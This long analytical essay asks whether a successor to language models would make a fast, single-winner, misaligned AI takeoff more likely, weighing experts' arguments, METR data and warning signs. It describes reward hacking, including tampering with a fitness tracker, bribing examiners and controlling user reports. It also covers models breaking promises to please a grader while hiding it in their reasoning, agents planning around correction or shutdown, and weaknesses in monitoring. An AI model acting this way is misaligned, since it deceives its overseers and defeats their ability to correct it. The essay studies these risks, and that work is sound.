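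Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If the reward depends on the steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam result could steal money for tutors or bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to control what the user reports. On Byrnes's reading, the reward might be any mixture of, say, 100 measurements. He thinks every mixture would be dangerous if a powerful enough agent maximised it, so a clever way of choosing between them would not produce a good reward.

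These examples assume an agent that can already overpower or deceive its user. Before agents can do that, Silver and Sutton's approach could work well, because developers would notice a fitness tracker in a paint shaker and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this testing and repair will keep producing useful agents for some time, but he expects it to fail when an agent can foresee the repair and plan around it. One reader suggested that developers will have to solve cheating anyway to build extremely capable agents. They will probably have to solve the cheating they can see, but that would still leave any cheating that an agent hides.

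Much therefore depends on how many rounds of correction developers get before an agent can resist them. A takeoff of several years could allow hundreds, while one lasting weeks could allow only a few. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the agent's incentive to seize power, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Sutskever told Patel that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient too. He thinks empathy arises because the brain understands others with the same circuits it uses to understand itself, which is efficient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so people would be a tiny minority of those the system cared about. Sutskever conceded that care for all sentient life might not be the best aim, and added that limiting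 the power of the strongest systems would help.

*Foom & Doom 2* disputes the idea that empathy follows automatically from understanding. A good understanding of someone else's pain can help a nurse relieve it or a torturer increase it. If Byrnes is right, Sutskever's system would need a separate reason to care, and Sutskever has not said publicly how he would provide one.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, would avoid giving the AI goals at all. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain what it observes and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would not try to change the world. People could use it for research or to supervise an ordinary AI agent, by blocking any action for which

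P(serious harm | action) > threshold

The threshold would have to be very strict. An agent that took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause serious harm about once a day on average.

Bengio's proposal avoids the problem of writing a good reward, but it has two others. A system that makes discoveries must decide which questions to pursue and which experiments to run, and Byrnes would say that doing this well requires aims. Someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then taking that action. The proposal is therefore more useful when a careful developer controls access to the system than when thousands of groups can build one.

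### Human social drives

Byrnes is trying to find a reward that would make an AI care about people. The human brain shows that a learning system can be highly capable and, in many cases, kind. He thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward using the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

He suspects that they respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. A reward based only on behaviour punishes a lie when somebody discovers it. A reward that also depended on the system's plans could discourage the intention to deceive before any lie had succeeded. This would require a reliable way to recognise such intentions inside a system whose concepts keep changing.

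Byrnes is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky, who often compares AI training to human evolution. Evolution shaped people's inborn drives, which then shaped their desires, and the result could depart at either stage from what evolution selected for. Programmers would write the drives of a brain-like system directly, which removes one stage. Byrnes also thinks an AI could have lasting preferences about both the future state of the world and its own conduct, such as wanting to be a good friend.

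A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* doubted that an AI would pass such preferences on to a successor it built. An AI that dislikes committing murder itself may not object to building another that will, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to want the same. Byrnes answered that people usually feel responsible for what they make, and that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. He was unsure whether a superintelligence would keep this feeling after examining it closely.

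Even human drives would be only a modest safeguard. People have selfish drives as well as kind ones, and nobody knows how an ordinary person would treat a world that could not resist, because nobody has ever had that much power. Timing is a larger problem. If superintelligence follows a new method's first impressive results within months, as Byrnes expects, researchers need to understand these drives before anyone discovers the method.

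### Whether a safe AI needs human motives

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions whether human-like motives are necessary, in response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives, that the things these systems want most would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence would get what it wanted.

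Carlsmith considers the strange drives plausible but denies that catastrophe follows from them. In his sense, a system with alien motives is one that can be expected to behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations. Image recognition networks are alien in this way. They handle ordinary photographs well, but a slight alteration can make one label a gorilla as a school bus. A catastrophe requires the odd behaviour to occur in the situations that matter and to take the form of a bid for power, and the argument from strange drives does not establish either condition.

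He thinks the older literature assumed that developers were choosing a dictator for the universe. Such a dictator would need nearly perfect values, and even a human one would be dangerous. He would rather build AI that follows instructions safely and helps people deal with whatever comes next. It could refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector does, without resisting retraining or shutdown.

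The main obstacle, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that a system that pursues a long-term result creatively and persistently has reasons to avoid being shut down, and developers would have to stop it from acting on them. He also thinks human text makes this easier, because it gives a model human concepts, such as goodness, that training can build on. A successor that learned without text would lack that advantage at first. If it later learned to read, it would understand what people mean by honesty, but that would not make it honest.

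A less human system would not necessarily be hostile, which weakens any claim that a new paradigm would make catastrophe nearly certain. But Carlsmith's alternative relies on people using early, fairly safe systems to prepare for stronger ones, and Byrnes's scenario would leave little time for that.

### Reward-seeking in today's models

The contrast between language models and reinforcement learners is already weakening. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models try to satisfy their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two. Any difference in the copies' later behaviour had to come from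 what they had learned about these preferences.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
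|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. In separate tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in about 30% of their written reasoning but acted to satisfy it about 40% of the time, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

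This is the best evidence so far that reward can displace what a model learned from people, since o3 began as an ordinary language model. The versions tested had no safety training, so it does not show that the released o3 behaved this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

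The variety of training might explain the difference. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets a thousandth of the practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice on every task. The toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that enough variety can make this habit dominant even if it was very rare at first. If that is right, agents that learned from every part of life, as Silver and Sutton want, would be especially prone to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

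Reward can also encourage good traits. OpenAI found in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations improved a model's results on other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with one small OpenAI model but got much weaker results with others. All these models had already learned from text what truthfulness is. That matters because, according to *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever is already common. A system without pretraining on text would start without those habits, so reinforcement learning couldn't strengthen them.

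Models' written reasoning is also becoming less human. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proved that training on examples limits how far a model's reasoning can drift from normal language, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when a model learned to do something its pretrained version could not be made to do.

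This closely fits Byrnes's argument, since the reasoning stays readable while ability comes from human text and becomes strange when ability comes from elsewhere. Koller also proved that developers cannot limit the drift away from readable reasoning without limiting the expected reward. Developers might accept a small loss of reward to keep the reasoning readable, but competition would make a large loss hard to accept.

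### Which safety methods would still work

In its April 2025 plan for making AGI safe, Google DeepMind assumed that AI would continue to develop within the current paradigm and that there would be no large, sudden jumps in capability. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that builds language models, but both would be false in the scenario Byrnes describes.

Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects many or most safety techniques to carry over to any kind of machine learning. He names training on human ratings, interpretability (the study of a network's internal activity) and control (limiting the harm a system could do even if it were hostile). He also expects developers to use language models as components of the new system, which would preserve some of the existing tools.

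| Method | What it relies on | Prospects with a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the system's reasoning | Thoughts written in human language | Poor, unless a language model does the planning |
| Training on human ratings | Good behaviour that training can select | Disputed; Byrnes thinks it would fail |
| Interpretability | Access to the network and recognisable concepts inside it | Fair, but researchers would need new tools |
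| Control | Secure computers and monitors that can keep up | Good at first, worse as the system gets stronger |
| AI supervising AI | A trustworthy supervisor that understands the work | Disputed |
| Testing before release | A system that stays the same afterwards | Poor for a system that keeps learning |

The dispute about supervision matters most because many companies plan to have weaker AI systems check stronger ones. Byrnes thinks language models would be trustworthy enough to supervise a brain-like system, but not competent enough. A weaker brain-like system might be competent, but nobody would know how to make it trustworthy. It would also have to learn the same new ideas as the stronger system to follow its work, and those ideas might change the weaker system's aims too.

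He doubts that spot checks would help. If an AI has spent six months building a company, each decision depends on what it learned along the way, so a supervisor who sees only one decision in a thousand cannot judge it without repeating much of the work. This overstates the problem, since auditors find fraud in businesses they understand less well than the managers do, by checking bank balances and stock without relying on the managers' reasoning. Supervisors of a brain-like system could do the same for results that leave physical or financial evidence, but these checks would tell them little about a plan the system had not yet carried out.

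Some replacements for language models could be easier to supervise in this respect. A planner of LeCun's kind has an explicit objective and predicts the result of each action before taking it, so engineers could inspect the objective and the predictions. But each prediction would be a list of numbers that leaves out much of the scene, and engineers would need to know that it still included the people there.

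## How much a shift would add to the odds of the whole scenario

A fast takeoff, a single winner and alien goals could all occur without a new learning method. A shift therefore adds the difference between the chance of all three with a new method and the chance without one. That difference has changed during 2026 because language models now do much of the research that improves AI, and they might also discover the method that replaces them.

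### Who would find the new method

Byrnes expects people rather than language models to find the new method. He says the important work is coming from researchers who experiment with small models and publish papers and code that hardly anyone notices. Language models help these researchers as other programming tools do, but he doubts the models will ever become independent researchers. He told Liron that a component of the new method may look worthless to anyone who judges it by what it does for language models, just as a spacecraft's heat tile does nothing for an aeroplane.

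One reader of Byrnes's essay thought this made AGI less urgent. In that reader's view, the main reason to expect a better method soon is that language models might invent it, but they would first have to match human researchers. If they never do, people will have to find the method themselves, and neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's learning algorithm without finding it.

AI agents are well suited to research whose results a computer can score, because they can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Deciding which problems are worth studying takes judgement, which is much harder to score.

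METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on tasks that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's latest results on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

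Inventing a learning method takes both kinds of work. An agent can train a small network and measure how much data it needs, but it also has to decide which unimpressive ideas deserve another year of work. If Byrnes is right that the parts achieve little until they are all in place, a search that keeps only changes that raise a score will discard them. If Greenblatt is right that crude versions already do something useful, the same search could improve them step by step.

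If an attempt is cheap enough for someone to make the discovery in a basement, it is also cheap enough to make an automated search by a large company practical. One estimate from 2025 put the cost of 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly the compute of a human lifetime, at about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations would cost about $13,000, and a company could run a thousand complete attempts for $13 million. People could hardly design and analyse that many experiments, but a large group of AI agents might.

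It is less clear whether companies would order such a search. Astral Codex Ten argues that leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still improves language models. Their agents would then spend most of their time on language models, and outsiders would have a better chance of finding a new paradigm first. If scaling stalled, the companies would have a reason to search and far more agents than anyone else.

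### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In 2025, Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard approximation. At the time, nobody had found a proof, despite a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

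AI had made rapid progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to prove it in August. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and human experts worked through the argument.

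A person still played a large part in the final proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, but experts have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Several proof-checking programs accepted the steps, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the next day.

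The proof removes one reason for thinking that only people could find the missing algorithm. A problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years was solved within months of models becoming good enough to help. But mathematics offers an exact target and an easy, reliable way to check every step, whereas nobody can specify exactly what a better learning method must satisfy. Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, and a bad idea about learning may survive until someone tests it in a large training run.

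The form of the proof also fits Byrnes's comparison poorly, because he argued that an idea can be very hard to find and still look simple afterwards. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Somebody may still find a short proof. But if AI agents discovered a learning method in the same way, the first working version would be huge and clumsy and the elegant one would come later, which is the order Greenblatt expects.

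The result is also relevant to Byrnes's doubt that language models can keep building new knowledge on new knowledge. After the Liron interview, a reader suggested that each generation of models could train the next on what it had learned. Byrnes replied that the models would also train on their own mistakes and gradually get worse. A proof checker prevents this by rejecting false steps. Williams thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written, so where such a checker exists, models can help build a very large body of new results. Research on learning methods would have to rely on experiments instead, which are slower and less reliable than a proof checker.

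### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

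In the main measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

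Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out how much research labour a doubling implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that models improve through both extra training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. She allows for a range of two to three times.

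Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling or tripling the pace of research requires 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed up their work about 12 times.

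The answer is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of one half, tripling the rate would take only 4.8 times as much labour, rather than nine times. An exponent of one half also makes further acceleration harder, since tripling the rate again would take another ninefold increase in labour. Cotra nevertheless finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, with no new paradigm. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, though most of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

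In Bostrom's terms, automation raises optimization power, the effort that goes into making AI more capable, whatever method the AI uses. If that is already enough for a fast takeoff, a shift adds less speed than it would have added in 2020. It would also happen in a world where research is faster. Byrnes's upper guess of 30 person-years of remaining work would take a team of fifty about seven months. With ten times the labour, it would take

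30 / (50 × 10) = 0.06 years, or about three weeks

provided that experiments could keep up. Greenblatt's thousandfold inefficiency would take about 4.6 years to remove at Redwood's rate of 4.5-fold a year, but only about a year and a half if algorithms improved three times as fast. Automation therefore brings Greenblatt's estimate closer to Byrnes's without requiring a simple core of intelligence. Both calculations assume that AI agents would be as useful with an unfamiliar method as they are with language models. They might not be, since their training includes a great deal of published work on language models and little on whatever comes next.

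### When a shift might come

Alexander bases his estimate of the timing on Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

P = t / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last advance was T years ago, the next is more than t years away only if that fraction is below T / (T + t), so the chance that it comes within t years is t / (T + t).

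Alexander uses two starting points, the transformer in 2017 and modern deep learning in 2010. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and LeCun expects the successor to language models to use it too.

| Years ahead (t) | Advance as big as the transformer (T = 9) | Advance as big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
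| 20 | 69% | 56% |

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give it about a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a missing idea as proof that AGI is decades away. But the estimate depends heavily on which past advance one chooses, and the rule provides no way to determine how big an advance AGI needs. His own list of landmarks also includes step-by-step reasoning, from 2024, which implies a 71% chance of a comparable advance within five years, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, which implies an 8% chance.

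The rule also implies that an advance becomes less likely each year it doesn't happen. With T = 9, the chance in the first year is 10%, but after ten more years without an advance, the chance in the following year would be 5%. That decline is strange in a field that keeps growing, and Alexander himself expects advances to come sooner than the rule predicts, partly because AI will contribute.

One correction is to count research effort instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that effort doubles every three years. Researchers would then do as much work in the next 2.7 years as they did in the past nine, so the even-odds date would move from nine years away to 2.7 years away. But only work that could lead to a new method should count, and most current effort goes into language models.

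The falling price of compute is a separate reason to expect a much better paradigm. One person estimated that a human lifetime's compute cost $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later, which would let many more researchers experiment at that scale. But they thought cheap compute alone could justify at most about a 25% chance of such a paradigm within ten years, which is below both ten-year figures in the table.

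A shift also has to come before language models reach superintelligence on their own. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If a successor had only one or two years to arrive, the rule with T = 9 would give it a 10% to 18% chance. Even that range is too high, because an advance as important as the transformer might improve language models instead of replacing them.

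### Estimating the three features together

The chance of the whole scenario is

P(all three) = P(fast) × P(single winner | fast) × P(alien goals | fast and single winner)

The vertical bar means "given". Here a takeoff is fast if AI goes from doing most AI research to superintelligence in under a year. A method that never reaches superintelligence counts as not fast. The single winner may be a system or a project. "No shift" means language models remain the leading method.

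The table gives illustrative inputs for readers persuaded by Byrnes, by Greenblatt and by LeCun. None of the three has published these numbers.

| Persuaded by | Shift? | Fast | Single winner, given fast | Alien goals, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Byrnes | No | 5% | 60% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Greenblatt | Yes | 35% | 40% | 40% | 5.6% |
| Greenblatt | No | 30% | 30% | 25% | 2.3% |
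| LeCun | Yes | 5% | 30% | 10% | 0.15% |
| LeCun | No | 1% | 30% | 30% | 0.09% |

Byrnes's followers would give language models only a small chance of a fast takeoff because Byrnes doubts that these models can reach superintelligence at all. If they did, he would expect heavy reinforcement learning to have made them ruthless, which explains the 70%. If a successor replaces language models, the result is close to his published view. When Liron pressed him for an overall probability of doom, he gave 90%, with many caveats.

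Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years and says this depends little on language models, so a shift would hardly change his odds of a fast takeoff. Alien goals would be more likely with a new method, but he expects many safety techniques to carry over and developers to use human data. LeCun considers his own designs safer than language models, so people who agree with him would think a shift makes alien goals less likely.

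For a reader persuaded by Byrnes, a shift makes the scenario about 37 times as likely, almost entirely because a fast takeoff becomes 18 times as likely. The other two inputs rise by factors of 1.6 and 1.3. For a reader persuaded by Greenblatt, a shift makes the scenario about 2.5 times as likely, and the largest factor is 1.6, for goals. Which input matters most therefore depends on whether the reader thinks language models could take off quickly on their own.

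Assuming a shift happens, the three readers' estimates also differ most for speed, by a factor of 18, compared with 9 for alien goals and about 3 for a single winner. No single input explains the gap between Byrnes's and Greenblatt's totals. Replacing Greenblatt's 35% for speed with Byrnes's 90% raises Greenblatt's total from 5.6% to 14%, and replacing either of the other inputs instead raises it to about 13%.

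Cotra's extrapolation can be tested in the same table. If AI research is already accelerating so strongly that a fast takeoff has a 70% chance with or without a shift, Greenblatt's totals rise to 11% with a shift and 5.3% without one. The shift then adds nothing through speed, but it still doubles the risk because it makes a single winner and alien goals more likely.

These totals apply once we know whether a shift has occurred. Before that, the possibility of a shift adds

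P(shift) × [P(all three | shift) − P(all three | no shift)]

If the chance of a shift in the next five years is 36%, as Lindy's law gives, the possibility of a shift adds 27 percentage points to the probability of the whole scenario for a reader persuaded by Byrnes, 1.2 points for one persuaded by Greenblatt and 0.02 points for one persuaded by LeCun. The 36% is probably too high, for the reasons above, but disagreement about what a shift would do matters far more than any plausible error in its timing. Halving the chance of a shift halves each figure, while replacing Greenblatt's inputs with Byrnes's raises the result more than twentyfold.

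### Published forecasts of takeoff speed

Published forecasts give some check on the first input, speed. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Using 10% for speed in Greenblatt's row would cut his total with a shift from 5.6% to 1.6%.

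That comparison is rough. The survey measures from a later starting point than the table does, which makes a short takeoff more likely, and it allows two years instead of one. Its respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed. Christiano's 2018 estimate of about one in three is much closer to the table's 30% to 35%, though he defined takeoff by economic growth.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study for METR, noted that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI agents do the research, but that people still disagreed sharply. It suggested that in under a decade, AI might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Fifteen months later, METR found that research at one company was running at twice its old pace.

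Recent forecasting errors have underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times was well below METR's central estimate, and Mowshowitz puts actual progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario many people had considered extreme. These errors are a reason to raise the chance of a fast takeoff without a shift, but they are weaker evidence about a takeoff after a shift, because the forecasts were about language models and a new method would start from a different point.

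### Why the features are not independent

Estimating the three features separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer, because the same facts influence all of them. Suppose we think two worlds are equally likely. In one, the new method needs almost no further work after its first impressive results and relies little on human data, as Byrnes expects. In the other, it improves slowly and builds on language models.

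| | Fast | Single winner | Alien goals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's world | 90% | 80% | 80% | 57.6% |
| The slower world | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 29% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%, less than half the correct 29%. The features tend to occur together, so someone who gives each a 50% chance, multiplies them, and concludes that the whole scenario is unlikely has counted the same uncertainty three times. The conditional formula avoids this mistake only if each input takes the earlier ones into account. For example, learning that a takeoff was fast should make us more confident that the method was of Byrnes's kind, and we should therefore raise the chances of a single winner and alien goals.

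Cheap compute has a more complicated effect. It makes a fast takeoff more likely, because existing data centres could run huge numbers of experiments and copies, but it also lets many more groups build the system. Suppose that a cheap method has an 80% chance of a fast takeoff and a 30% chance of a single winner, and an expensive one has a 30% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the second. If the two methods are equally likely, and speed and the number of winners are otherwise unrelated, the chance of getting both is

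(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 2 = 21%

Multiplying the averages, 55% and 45%, gives about 25%. Here treating the features as independent makes the combination look more likely than it is.

Which effect is stronger depends on the leader's head start. If a method needs a lot of compute, and takeoff lasts twelve months with the leader six months ahead, rivals have time to respond. A method that needs little compute might shorten the takeoff to two months and the lead to three, and the leader would then finish before anyone else had begun. But if the developers had already published the important ideas, rivals could be only weeks behind. A low compute requirement therefore makes a single winner more likely if the method stays secret and less likely if it does not, and Byrnes expects most of the early research to be public.

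## What warning signs would show a shift

If Byrnes is right, outsiders would see very little warning. He expects the new method to look like a collection of toy demonstrations, perhaps with a profitable niche in robotics, until at most two years before superintelligence. Its developers might never release it, or even use it much themselves, because it could pass human ability while they were still testing it. By his standard, a method stops looking irrelevant once it helps with AI research, opens a large new market or is just visibly intelligent. Language models met this undemanding standard long ago.

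Even an attentive regulator might miss such a method. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a more powerful paradigm already describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks they are generally sincere. A system that keeps learning is also hard to test, because it might not understand something during a test and work it out a week later.

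If bad versions come before good ones, as Greenblatt expects, people would get much more warning. The developers of a crude version that needed a huge cluster would have to raise money, order chips and probably sell something. One reader of Byrnes's essay hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, so that people could watch a machine improve while it was still weak. Warning signs are therefore most useful if Greenblatt is right, and people would also have more time to respond in that case.

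### Seven signs

The thresholds in the fourth column of this table are rough, untested judgments about how large a change would have to be before ordinary progress became a poor explanation for it.

| Sign | Data that would show it | Latest reading | What would count | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models stall while spending rises | Best scores on tests with room left, compared with spending on compute | No stall; progress has sped up since 2024 | No gain for a year at several leading companies | Tests near their maximum; companies holding models back |
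| Ability per unit of compute jumps | Scores and training compute for each system | OpenAI's prediction error is falling about seven times as fast as before, but outsiders do not know the compute | The same ability for a hundredth of the compute of models from the same month | Better data; more reinforcement learning |
| A small laboratory matches the leaders | Private test scores, chips used, training data | No confirmed case | A match using 1% of the leaders' compute and none of their models' answers | Distillation |
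| Strong results with little human data | A record of everything the system learned from | Board games and other narrow tasks | Broad skill in language, programming or research | Human knowledge that enters through a simulator or a language model |
| Lasting learning after release | Repeated tests with saved notes deleted | Unconfirmed reports about one company | Skills that build on one another for months | Long memory; searching old files |
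| Leading companies move compute to another method | Compute used for each learning method | Anthropic publishes some figures on its compute | A tenth of research compute at two companies | New video or robotics products |
| Promising research goes unpublished | Papers, code and job moves in one field | Leading companies already keep many methods secret | Several active groups go quiet at about the same time | Ordinary trade secrecy; failed projects |

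### Stalls and breaks in the trend

A stall in language model progress would give companies a reason to look for another method, but it would not show that anyone had found one. Continued progress would not be very reassuring either. Byrnes thinks language models could keep improving at what they already do well while a better method matured elsewhere.

Language model progress is not currently stalling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete began rising 40% faster that October.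 Both changes came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models and increased reinforcement learning, so they reflect a new stage in training language models.

Epoch's comparison uses two years of scores on each side of the break. Byrnes's estimate implies a takeoff of at most seven months for a team of fifty, which would end long before anyone had two years of scores from after the break.

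Public scores could also stall while research is going well. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and a few such delays would flatten a chart of those scores. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The most striking recent break is in pretraining loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts text. For a passage of N tokens it is

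loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A year of recent improvement would have taken about seven years at the old rate.

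All 13 systems are language models, although this looks like a break that a new paradigm would produce. A change in the training text, larger training runs or better algorithms could each lower the loss, and outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing how much compute each model used. The break had also been under way for nine months before the public could see it.

Pretraining loss has a more basic limitation as a warning sign, because it is defined only for systems that predict text. LeCun's planners predict summaries of a scene, so they have no comparable figure. A brain-like learner might reason very well but still be poor at predicting a stranger's next word. A chart of pretraining loss would therefore omit such a successor or make it look weak.

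A common scale of ability, such as the one that Ho and colleagues built from many tests, is better for this purpose. Their method can detect sudden accelerations, and it doesn't assume any particular relation between ability and compute. Any system that can sit the tests can go on the scale. If it matches language models with G times less compute, and ordinary progress makes training g times as efficient each year, the jump is equivalent to

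log G / log g years of ordinary progress

If efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, a hundredfold saving equals about two to four years of progress. The comparison has to be with language models from the same month, because on MIRI's highest estimate of how fast followers catch up, a hundredfold saving over a model released 14 months earlier would be normal.

### Cheap rivals and systems that teach themselves

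If a small laboratory matched the leading companies, outsiders would notice at once, but they might misjudge how much less compute it had used. Most estimates of the leaders' compute are guesses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate what its models need. Suppose people believe that a leading model took 10^27 operations when it took 5 × 10^25. A laboratory that matched it with 10^25 would seem 100 times as efficient when it was only five times as efficient.

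Distillation is the other likely explanation when a system succeeds with few resources. An evaluator would need to inspect the training data to rule it out, and also to check any claim that a system learned with little human help. Such claims are becoming harder to check as language models produce more of the world's text and software. A system trained entirely in a simulator might still absorb a great deal of human knowledge if a language model wrote the simulator.

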